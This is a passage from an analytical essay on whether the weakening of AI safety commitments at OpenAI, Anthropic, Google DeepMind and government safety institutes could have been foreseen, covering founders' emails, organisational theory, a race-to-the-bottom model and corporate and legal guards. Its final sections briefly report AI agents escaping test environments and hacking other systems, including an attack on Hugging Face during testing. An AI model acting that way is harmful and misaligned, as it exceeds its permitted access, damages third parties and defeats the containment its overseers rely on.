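Callon is even more sceptical. He asks who could have predicted that the behaviour of larvae would influence the fishermen, and replies that such relationships become "visible and plausible only after the event". He is right about the sequence of events, but people at St Brieuc had some idea of how it might end. The researchers' reports described men who would fish down to the last scallop, and year-round dredging had helped to empty the seabed at Brest. A careful reader of those reports could have expected some fishermen to go after the reserve eventually, but could not have predicted the year.

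### Public warnings about OpenAI

The best-known early criticism of OpenAI, Scott Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), appeared on his blog Slate Star Codex six days after the company's launch. Alexander imagined a race between Dr Good, who tests an AI for as long as safety requires, and Dr Amoral, who doesn't bother. If Dr Good publishes the designs, Dr Amoral can download them and switch on the AI first, which leaves the timing to the most careless person in the world. Alexander thought this would be most dangerous in a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from well below human ability to far above it very quickly.

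Alexander's warning was dated and specific, but he feared that OpenAI would keep its promise to share its work, and it instead became more secretive. By his reasoning, this made the world safer. He had even hoped that OpenAI's leaders would have "a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly".

The end of his essay fits later events better. Alexander had heard from people in the field that competition was increasing, and he feared that developers would sacrifice every other value to avoid being overtaken. He called the founding of OpenAI something like "an act of desperation". This could easily describe OpenAI or Anthropic in 2026. But he did not say which promises anyone would break or by when, so he would not have been proved wrong if OpenAI had stayed loyal.

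In August, Krakovna (2016) noted in *Clopen AI* that safety researchers disagreed about openness. She cited *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that a journal published the following year. Bostrom observed that a project could start open and close later, gaining the early benefits of openness without the later dangers. But a reversible policy "cannot serve as a credible commitment" to share the benefits of advanced AI. He had identified why OpenAI's promise of openness was weak, though he did not predict that OpenAI would withdraw it.

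Bostrom came closer to a forecast when he discussed pausing. He imagined a control method that needed six more months of work after the rest of a system was finished. In a close race, a team that stopped to do this work might lose its lead to a less careful rival, so a leader might be unable to pause. Nine years later, Anthropic cited competition when it gave up its promise to pause. Bostrom had described this pressure before Anthropic existed. A leader that kept such a promise in a close race would have been evidence against his argument, and Anthropic's pause on new releases in November 2026 is weak evidence against it, though the company did not stop training. The companies could hardly have missed the argument, since Bostrom thanked all three founders of DeepMind for comments and discussion.

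*OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, an essay from the same period that cites both Alexander and Bostrom, argued instead that a credible rival made DeepMind more dangerous, whatever DeepMind had been like before, and that publishing results would help create further rivals who might care less about safety. This was a serious objection to founding OpenAI but not a warning of betrayal, because if the argument is right, OpenAI would have done this harm even while keeping every promise it made.

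### What the founders wrote to each other

On 2 January 2016 somebody sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay and called OpenAI's approach "actually very dangerous". Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) identifies the sender as Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders. Ilya Sutskever replied that it would make sense to "start being less open" as they got closer to building AI. He said everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for recruitment for the time being. Musk answered Sutskever's email with "Yup".

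OpenAI had launched three weeks earlier with a promise to encourage publication, so its leaders foresaw the change almost from the start. Outsiders could not read the exchange until OpenAI published it during the dispute with Musk. They might have learned something similar from Greg Brockman, another founder, who in March 2016 drafted a reply to a fact-checker at *Wired*. He wrote that giving away research was best in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately.

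The founders also discussed a for-profit company early on. In a November 2015 message in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, sent before the launch, Musk suggested an ordinary corporation "with a parallel nonprofit". By July 2017 Brockman had a timetable: a non-profit until the end of that year, a for-profit company from 2018, and a government project at an unknown later date. OpenAI created the for-profit company in March 2019.

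At least one prominent supporter of the safety agenda seems to have known of these plans. In September 2017 Shivon Zilis, who acted as Musk's link to OpenAI, passed on Altman's account that "Holden" was "irked" by the move towards a for-profit company. He had possibly offered more money if OpenAI remained a non-profit, but had not firmly committed to it. This was evidently Holden Karnofsky, who had joined OpenAI's board after Open Philanthropy's grant. If this second-hand account is accurate, the agenda's representative on the board saw the change coming eighteen months ahead and tried to prevent it. In January 2018 some of OpenAI's safety staff also learned of a plan to raise money by selling digital tokens. They had many concerns about it, and OpenAI soon dropped the idea.

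OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) reproduces Brockman's private notes from 6 November 2017, in which he refused to declare a commitment to the non-profit because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A B-corp is a business with a declared public purpose.) Musk's lawyers quoted this as evidence of concealment. OpenAI replies that Brockman was explaining why he and Sutskever would not accept Musk's conditions, and that nobody told Musk they had accepted. On either reading, Brockman knew that a for-profit company was a real possibility.

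The founders deserve little credit as forecasters, because they were partly describing their own plans. They did much worse on matters they did not control. In July 2017 Sutskever expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years. In January 2018 Brockman thought OpenAI was on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, in three years. In December 2018 Musk put OpenAI's chance of remaining relevant alongside Google at "0%. Not 1%" unless it changed dramatically, and said it needed billions of dollars a year immediately. He was right that it needed billions, but ten weeks later Altman was already discussing an investment of that size.

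The founders also expected the wrong company to turn dangerous. In a September 2017 letter, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that they shared his fear that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship". This has not happened at DeepMind. They also feared that Musk would keep absolute control of OpenAI "despite current intent to the contrary", and told Altman that they did not understand why he wanted so much to be chief executive. Six years later Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman. The letter shows that they distrusted Altman early, but they were asking him to explain himself and made no testable prediction.

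Andrej Karpathy made a better prediction. He had left OpenAI for Tesla, Musk's car company, and in January 2018 he warned that building a product would "steal focus from AI research" and that investors might press OpenAI in the wrong directions. Jan Leike complained of something very similar when he resigned in 2024. But Karpathy was arguing for attaching OpenAI to his new employer, and he also doubted that a for-profit OpenAI could catch up with Google.

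The jury in Musk's case found that he knew of the restructuring plans as early as 2021, so his 2024 claim missed the three-year deadline for suing, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken its word (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The finding concerns a change that had already begun by 2021, so it does not show what a donor could have predicted in 2015.

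### Why people expected Anthropic to stay loyal

The people who trusted Anthropic had good reasons. Its founders had left OpenAI over safety, it had kept its first model from the public, and in September 2023 it put in writing its promise to pause. Tallinn had doubts when he invested, but the public learned of them from an interview about two years later, which is weaker evidence than a letter written at the time.

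Anthropic itself gave one of the clearest warnings. In the second version of its scaling policy, published in October 2024, it wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if a rival crossed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. A careful reader therefore knew, sixteen months before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, that competition could loosen its commitments. But the clause covered only one situation, and the policy still required Anthropic to hold back dangerous models, so readers could reasonably treat the clause as an exception and keep relying on the promise.

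By 2023, a supporter could also have argued that OpenAI, the last safety-minded company, had turned commercial within a few years and that this one would need even more money. That is a fair argument for caution, but a single earlier case is weak evidence of how likely it was to happen again.

### Political promises in 2024

The best public warning in any of these cases concerned the American institute. In July 2024 the Republican Party adopted a platform that promised to repeal President Biden's "dangerous" executive order on AI, which had led to the institute's creation. Polls showed a close election, so anyone who relied on the order that summer could have put its chance of surviving at not much better than even. Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025, on his first day in office.

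The platform was a poorer guide to what would happen to the institute, which it did not mention. A supporter who concluded that Trump would close the institute would have been wrong. Those who expected in early 2025 that it would turn from testing models to speeding up AI were also largely wrong, since by May 2026 it had testing agreements with five leading developers. And the Republicans' promise of less regulation gave no hint that their administration would force an American company to withdraw its best models.

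In Britain, the Labour Party's statements gave mixed evidence of what it would do about AI safety. Its June 2024 manifesto made economic growth its first mission for government, but also promised binding regulation of the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. In January 2025 Prime Minister Keir Starmer backed an AI Opportunities Action Plan that was mostly about growth and computing power. The plan also recommended that the government continue to support and expand the AI Safety Institute, including its research on society's resilience. A month later Peter Kyle renamed the institute and ended its work on bias.

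The emphasis on growth was therefore not a useful warning. Rishi Sunak's government had also wanted growth from AI, and it had originally given the institute the work on bias. On paper, there was more reason to expect Labour to keep the institute as it was than to change it. The American vice-president's hostility to talk of AI safety at the Paris summit was a more useful sign, but he spoke only days before Kyle's announcement.

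### Michels, Selznick and the pull of survival

Someone with no inside knowledge could still have drawn on general theories of how organisations change. In *Political Parties* (1911), the German-born sociologist Robert Michels asked why parties that workers had founded to gain power for themselves came under the control of a few leaders. He argued that a mass party cannot decide everything in meetings, so it hires full-time officials. Ordinary members come to depend on these officials, who become skilled at the work and control the party's money, newspapers and information. The officials' own income and standing depend on the party's survival, so they avoid anything that might destroy it, including the revolution it was meant to bring about. Michels called this the iron law of oligarchy. His main example was the German Social Democratic Party. Three years after the book appeared, the party's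 members of parliament voted to fund Germany's part in the First World War, although the party had opposed war for years.

OpenAI fits this account fairly well. In July 2017 Sutskever wanted it to grow from 55 people to 200 by January 2020, and to increase its spending on hardware exponentially each year. An organisation with that many salaries and that much hardware to pay for has a strong reason to prefer whatever keeps it running.

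But Michels expected the same of every organisation, so a donor cannot use his law to predict which of two companies will stay loyal. The law also has exceptions, such as the American printers' union. Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman showed in *Union Democracy* (1956) that the union had two lasting internal parties, which regularly voted each other's leaders out.

Philip Selznick's theory is more specific because it focuses on whoever an organisation cannot do without. In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) he studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, an agency Congress created in 1933 to build dams, sell electricity and improve farming in a poor region. Private power companies were hostile to it and it needed allies in the valley, so it ran its farm programme through the state agricultural colleges and their advisers, who had close ties to an organisation of better-off farmers.

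These allies defended the agency in politics, but they also changed what it did. The agency had planned to buy and keep broad strips of land around its reservoirs for public use. Its agricultural staff, who sided with the colleges, pressed it to buy much less. The agency also gradually came to oppose other federal agencies that were trying to help poorer farmers. This is the most damaging form of co-optation, because the agency had given its new allies actual influence over policy as well as seats on committees.

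Selznick's approach would have worked well for OpenAI. An analyst who asked in 2017 what OpenAI could not do without would have answered computing power, and looked for whoever could pay for it. The approach would have worked badly for the government institutes. The British institute depends on developers for access to their models, yet it has published many findings they cannot have liked. In the American case, a Selznick-style analyst would also have watched the companies, but the White House took control.

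### A model of the race

Two years before OpenAI was founded, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, modelled mathematically how competition can wear down safety. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *µ*, then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c − s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability *1 − s*.

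A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at *1 − e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When *µ* is large, skill decides the race and a team gains little by cutting corners.

The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. When teams do not know anyone's capability, including their own, a team that reduces its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε/µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so its expected gain is *εse/µ*. But it would have won anyway with probability *1/n*, and in those cases it has made disaster more likely by *ε*, so its expected loss is *ε/n*. Teams stop reducing safety when the gain equals the loss, which gives *s = µ/(en)*. If *µ* is at least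 as large as *en*, every team chooses complete safety.

Suppose two teams compete and *µ* is 1. At full enmity, *s* is 1/(1 × 2), or one-half, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If enmity halves, *en* falls to 1, both teams choose complete safety, and the risk disappears.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for better-informed teams. If a team knows only its own capability, it takes more precautions the more capable it is. If everyone's capability is public, the leading team can afford only as much safety as its lead over the second team allows. With *µ* still at 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

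| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Every figure gets worse when there are more teams, when there is more enmity between them, and when they know something about capability rather than nothing. All three conditions grew stronger after 2015. OpenAI's founders added a team, in open hostility to DeepMind, which Musk said in February 2016 was causing him "extreme mental stress". Companies now publish test scores, so everyone can see who is ahead.

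As a warning, though, the model has a serious gap, because its result depends on *µ*, which nobody had measured for real AI companies in 2013. If *µ* is 2 instead of 1, two teams that know nothing about capability choose complete safety even at full enmity, so a donor could not have known whether to expect reckless rivals or perfectly careful ones. The model also has a single race with no customers, laws or chance to renegotiate. *AI races*, an unpublished paper by the philosopher Toby Ord, uses a different simple model to argue that a race to very low safety is unlikely, because all the companies would prefer other arrangements, such as agreeing to publish their safety research.

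### When staying stops paying

An inequality illustrates why an ally can stay loyal for years and then leave without any change of character. Let *R* be what the role is worth to the ally, *L* what it would lose by leaving, and *G* what it would gain by leaving. The ally stays while *R + L > G*, though nobody can measure these quantities precisely.

Suppose *R* is 40, *L* is 30 and *G* starts at 10. The ally stays at first because *G* is below *R* + *L*, which is 70. If *G* doubles each year, it reaches 20, then 40, then 80, and the ally leaves before the end of the third year. Doubling *L* to 60 raises the threshold to 100, but this delays the departure by only six months. If *G* grows by half each year, the ally stays for nearly five years on the original terms. So if *G* keeps growing and nothing else changes, the ally will eventually leave, but a modest error in the estimated growth rate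 can shift the predicted date by years.

OpenAI's dealings with investors followed this pattern. In September 2016 Microsoft offered it $60 million of computing for $10 million, on condition that OpenAI promote Microsoft's products. Musk said the terms made him feel "nauseous", and within days Microsoft had dropped them. It was easy for OpenAI to stay independent when so little money was at stake. By March 2019 the sum under discussion was several billion dollars, and OpenAI had created a company that could accept it.

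A government can come to value its role less even when it would gain about as much from leaving as before. Biden's programme was worth little to Trump, who had campaigned against it, and he needed only to sign a document to cancel an executive order.

The inequality is easy to misuse after a defection, because an analyst can always decide that *G* must have been larger than it looked. It helps with prediction only if someone estimates the three quantities beforehand and states what evidence would prove the estimates wrong.

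### Direction, timing and form

| Change | Was the direction foreseeable? | Was the timing? | Was the form? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI became more secretive and commercial | Yes to its founders, partly to outsiders | Roughly, to its founders | Largely, to its founders |
| OpenAI refused chips to the Superalignment team | Only as a general risk | No | No |
| Google dropped its pledge on weapons | Yes, by May 2024 | No | Partly |
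| Anthropic gave up its promise to pause | Yes, if the race stayed close | No | Partly |
| The UK institute stopped its work on bias | Barely | No | No |
| Trump cancelled the order behind the US institute | Yes, by July 2024 | Yes, if he won | Yes for the order, no for the institute |

The direction of a defection was usually the easiest part to foresee, because it depended on lasting pressures such as the price of chips and the presence of rivals. DeepMind staff who protested against military contracts in May 2024 had seen the pressure on Google nine months before the company dropped its pledge. The main exception is Britain's decision to drop its work on bias. Ministers had no obvious need to do so, and the most plausible outside pressure came from an American administration that had been in office for less than a month.

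Timing depended much more on accidents. Google merged its laboratories in response to ChatGPT, whose success surprised even OpenAI. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days. Sutskever then lost his influence, and most of Kahn's sources thought this made the Superalignment team's shortage of chips worse. Nobody who joined the team in July 2023 could have planned for these events. The American case is different because elections have fixed dates.

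The form a change would take was the hardest part to foresee, and it often mattered most to the people who had relied on the ally. Someone who correctly expected Trump to cancel Biden's order might have prepared for a government that ignored dangerous models. Instead, the government kept testing them but stopped publishing the results, which called for different preparations.

Who could have known also matters. Karnofsky apparently heard about the for-profit plan in 2017, so it is fair to ask what he did with that knowledge. A researcher who joined the Superalignment team in 2023 had much less reason to expect what followed, because OpenAI had made a public pledge and had not yet broken one that specific.

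## Legal and financial guards on companies

Some founders expected money and competition to pull their companies away from safety, so they set up legal, financial or institutional guards to keep the companies to their role. In Callon's terms, these were devices of interessement. A charter clause or a board seat protects that role only when somebody with the right to use it does so and can enforce the decision, whereas the netting at St Brieuc kept starfish off the larvae whether or not anybody was watching.

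### DeepMind's ethics board

Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating the terms of DeepMind's sale, according to *DeepMind and Google*. Google agreed to let the laboratory operate separately and to have an ethics board. Under a reported "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement", this board, rather than Google alone, would control any AGI that DeepMind built.

The companies never disclosed who sat on the board, and it is not known to have changed any of Google's decisions. The agreement was also hard to enforce. DeepMind would normally be the one to complain of a breach, but Google owned it and could replace its directors.

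DeepMind's leaders spent years seeking firmer protection. Their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure used by non-profit groups (Singh, 2021, *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*). Google's parent company, Alphabet, called off the talks in late April 2021. An ethics board would still review DeepMind's work, but Google executives would fill most of its seats.

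DeepMind had little leverage over Alphabet. Alphabet paid for its salaries and computing, and in 2019 waived about £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. DeepMind's researchers could threaten to resign, but very few other employers had as many computer chips.

After the 2023 merger, the main protection left was Hassabis's authority over the combined laboratory. Like Sutskever's influence at OpenAI, this protection depended on one person staying in his job. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped aside as chief executive and turned more towards science, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). His colleague Koray Kavukcuoglu said the mission would not change, but that "we must operate with absolute intention and velocity".

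### OpenAI's cap on profits

When OpenAI created a company to raise money from investors in March 2019, it put the non-profit's board in control and limited what investors could earn. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds.

An investor receives profits up to a cap, which is a set multiple of the investment, and the non-profit receives the rest. For example, an investor who put in $10 million under a cap of 100 times could receive at most $1 billion. If the investor's share of the profits came to $400 million, the investor would keep it all. If it came to $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the non-profit would get $2 billion.

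The cap would weaken investors' interest in enormous profits. Someone who invested $10 million would gain nothing from returns beyond $1 billion, and so would have no financial reason to press for speed past that point. But a hundredfold return is so large that the cap did not change the usual incentives at any ordinary level of success. OpenAI and its investors could also renegotiate the cap whenever the company needed money. In 2023 OpenAI reportedly agreed to raise it by 20 per cent a year from 2025, which would have doubled it in about four years.

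OpenAI abolished the cap in October 2025, before it had large profits to divide. Investors received ordinary shares, and the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26 per cent of the company. The table applies both arrangements to the $10 million stake, leaving out employees and other investors.

| Profits on the stake | Non-profit's part under the cap | Non-profit's part with 26 per cent |
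|---|---|---|
| $400 million | Nothing | $104 million |
| $1 billion | Nothing | $260 million |
| $3 billion | $2 billion | $780 million |
| $100 billion | $99 billion | $26 billion |

The two arrangements are worth the same to the non-profit when *V* − 1 = 0.26*V* (in billions of dollars), so *V* is about $1.35 billion. The non-profit does better with shares below that figure and with the cap above it. The change therefore helped the non-profit in the more ordinary cases but hurt it in the case the cap was meant for, where AGI makes a company richer than any before it. The Foundation also received a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold after fifteen years, which makes up part of the difference.

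### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI's Charter includes a clause known in the field as the merge-and-assist clause. It commits OpenAI to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to AGI before OpenAI does. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

The clause would have taken a team out of the kind of race that Armstrong and colleagues had modelled. But OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, and it alone would judge whether a rival shared its values and how close the rival was. A company that wants to keep competing can always find a reason to doubt a rival on one of those points.

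OpenAI came nearest to a merger in November 2023, when its board reportedly approached Anthropic about one and Amodei declined. The board had just dismissed Altman and needed a chief executive, so it was hardly applying the clause. Three years later, when an Anthropic model set the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, OpenAI kept competing. It may have had good reasons under the Charter, but no outsider had standing to ask for them.

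### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Their power to do this was a legal guard on the company. As directors of the non-profit, they answered to no shareholders and had an undisputed right to choose who ran the business.

Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and the board reversed its decision to remove Altman, according to Fortune (2026). He was back within five days. Of the four directors who had voted to remove him, only Adam D'Angelo kept a seat.

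People disagree about whether Altman's dismissal concerned safety. Fortune says safety was reportedly part of the reason. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, concluded that the old directors had lost trust in Altman and were not acting on worries about product safety or the pace of development. Either way, the episode tested whether the board could overrule the company's management, as it might need to do to stop a dangerous project.

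The employees could make this threat because Microsoft held a licence to OpenAI's technology and owned the data centres, so they could have resumed much of their work there. California law voids non-compete agreements, so OpenAI could not have stopped them from joining Microsoft. Many also had money at stake in a pending sale of employees' shares, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The directors weakened their position by explaining almost nothing.

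Fortune compares OpenAI with the ice-cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted an independent board with authority over the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in the Israeli-occupied territories, and several American states withdrew almost $1 billion of pension money from Unilever. The law professor Jesse Fried called the arrangement "ill-considered" because the directors could do unlimited damage to Unilever, which could not easily remove them. The board kept its legal powers, but Unilever got round it in 2022 by selling the Israeli business to the local licensee, who went on selling in the territories.

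### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI next tried to end its non-profit's control of the business. It needed the agreement of two attorneys general, Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where it operates. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of charities, and OpenAI had named all of humanity as its beneficiary.

Jennings began her review in October 2024. In April 2025 a group of non-profits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI told Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition contained "serious misconceptions", but it had announced ten days earlier that the non-profit would stay in control. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes that decision to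 "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. Jennings's office had an interest in claiming credit, but OpenAI also cited its discussions with both offices when it announced the decision.

The business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, on these conditions among others:

- The non-profit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, directors may consider only the mission.
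- The non-profit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. Its chairman, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board.
- OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before the non-profit consents to a change of control, a new mission or a reduction of its own rights.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI allows a San Francisco court to settle disputes, and neither party can end the agreement alone. OpenAI's original Charter had no such enforcement. California can also hire experts to examine a proposed change at OpenAI's expense.

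These protections have gaps. The non-profit keeps control only while it holds a special class of shares, and its board can give them up. Notice lets Bonta's office prepare a challenge but doesn't give it a veto. Only two of the non-profit's directors have to stay off the company's board, so most of the people overseeing the company may also sit on its board. The committee may review how OpenAI develops models, but the strongest measure the agreement names is halting a release. That would not prevent harm during testing, which is when OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026.

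Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control was "illusory", because it had never imposed its values on the business. The dismissal of Altman was at least an attempt to use that control, but its outcome supports Weissman. If the Safety and Security Committee had any part in the delay of Astra in 2026, that would be better evidence against him, but it isn't clear whether it did.

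Microsoft renegotiated its terms with OpenAI in the same month that OpenAI accepted new guards from the states. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, but OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud computing from it. Microsoft also kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or the verified arrival of AGI, whichever came first. Earlier terms had let OpenAI's board alone decide when the company had reached AGI, at which point Microsoft's licence would no longer cover its newest systems. The new terms required a panel of experts to confirm that decision, so OpenAI lost a guard against its largest partner.

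### A donor goes to court

As a donor who had given OpenAI $38 million in its first years, Elon Musk tried to enforce its founding purpose in court. According to Ruwitch (2026), he wanted the court to make OpenAI and Microsoft pay up to $150 billion to the non-profit, remove Altman and Brockman, and dismantle the for-profit company. Such an order would have been the most drastic use of any guard described here.

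On 18 May 2026, nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing OpenAI. They returned their verdict while lawyers were already arguing about remedies. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it, AP reported. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* explains that the case ended without a ruling on the merits. An appeal would depend on whether a higher court could review the finding about when Musk knew of the alleged harm, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*.

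A time limit of this kind suits a single, obvious breach but works poorly for gradual change. OpenAI moved from laboratory to business over several years. A donor who sued in 2019 would have had little damage to show, because the non-profit was still in control and investors' profits were capped. By the time the damage was plain, the three years had passed. Musk also ran a competing AI company, which gave OpenAI's lawyers an easy explanation of his motives. Both difficulties are smaller for an attorney general, who can question each change as the company proposes it.

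### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a form that lets directors weigh a public purpose against profit. Its stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Anthropic has said it thought this form insufficient because it permits directors to consider the public but does not make them answer to it. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation for failing to strike a proper balance. They must own at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, at least $2 million worth if that is less. Since November 2026, a safety charity could gain the right to sue by buying $2 million worth of shares. It would probably lose, because courts accept almost any balance struck by informed directors who have no personal interest in the decision.

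Anthropic added the Long-Term Benefit Trust to make directors more accountable. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by lawyers who had advised the company and published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the design. The trust holds Class T shares, which earn no money but let it elect directors. Its five trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, serve one-year terms and choose their own successors.

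The first trustees included Paul Christiano, who left in 2024 for the US institute. By late October 2026, one of the five seats was empty and the remaining trustees were Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees can hire advisers, but none of these four made a career in the safety research that the trust exists to protect.

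The trust elects four of the board's seven directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong analysis dated 7 October, reports that one of those four seats had been vacant since Jay Kreps resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the trust alongside Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and an investors' representative. The chief executive breaks ties, so Dario Amodei would have decided any vote that split along those lines. The trust's fourth director had joined only in April, so its majority seems to have lasted a few weeks before Kreps left, and the trustees were slow to restore it.

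The rules for changing the trust's powers are unusually hard to establish. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could alter it without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would grow as the trust gained power. AI Lab Watch objected that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Two years later, loops found no such mechanism in the company's certificate of incorporation and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, criticized the same secrecy four days before Anthropic filed for its share offering.

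That filing, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), set out a new division of power.

| Share class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | At most 49.9 per cent of general votes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 per cent of general votes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
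| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mostly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them |

The founders' single share earns nothing, so they keep control even if they give away nearly all their wealth. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that if most of the founders cannot agree, the share votes in proportion to the public's votes, and that it lapses once fewer than three founders have remained for 90 days. The trust's share has no such provision for lapsing. *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (Ya Libnan, 2026) reports that Anthropic justified the arrangement by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

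This is a strong guard against shareholders. An investor who wants Anthropic to release a model sooner cannot outvote the founders, however many shares they buy. It is much less convincing as a guard against the founders. As Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, Anthropic wrote in the filing that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. The trust's main power is to choose and remove directors. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, Anthropic has formally given its staff something like the power that OpenAI's staff seized in November 2023.

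Business partners have other ways to influence a company. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Amazon has agreed to hold no more than 12 per cent of Anthropic. Google's shares carry almost no votes, but Anthropic is still under pressure because it could lose $30 billion by missing a revenue target.

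Anthropic is not publicly known to have reversed any decision because of the trust. The trust was already in place in February 2026, when the company dropped its promise to pause. The trustees may have agreed with that choice, or they may have won arguments in private on other matters, but outsiders can only guess until the trustees publish something about their work.

### Laws as guards

Companies can amend their own guards, but they need legislators to repeal a law. By the end of 2026, three American states and the European Union had passed laws that put duties on the developers of the most powerful models.

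| Law | Start | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Duties similar to California's, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
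| EU AI Act | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Test the most powerful models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents |

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, and New York's fines reach $1 million for a first one. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or $1 million about every eight minutes. The European Commission can fine a company 3 per cent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic earned revenue at the same rate for a full year, 3 per cent would be about $2 billion. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, which might matter more to a company than a fine.

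SB 53 lets the state hold a company to its published framework, but the company may revise that framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. About eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic replaced its promise to pause, and nothing in SB 53 prevented this. Illinois goes further by bringing in outside auditors, but they will not start until 2028, and they will also check the company's work largely against its own plans.

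The European law now faces its first serious test. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research and so does not cover tests of this kind. If they are right, the law has the same gap as OpenAI's safety committee, because the powers of both are clearest when a model is released.

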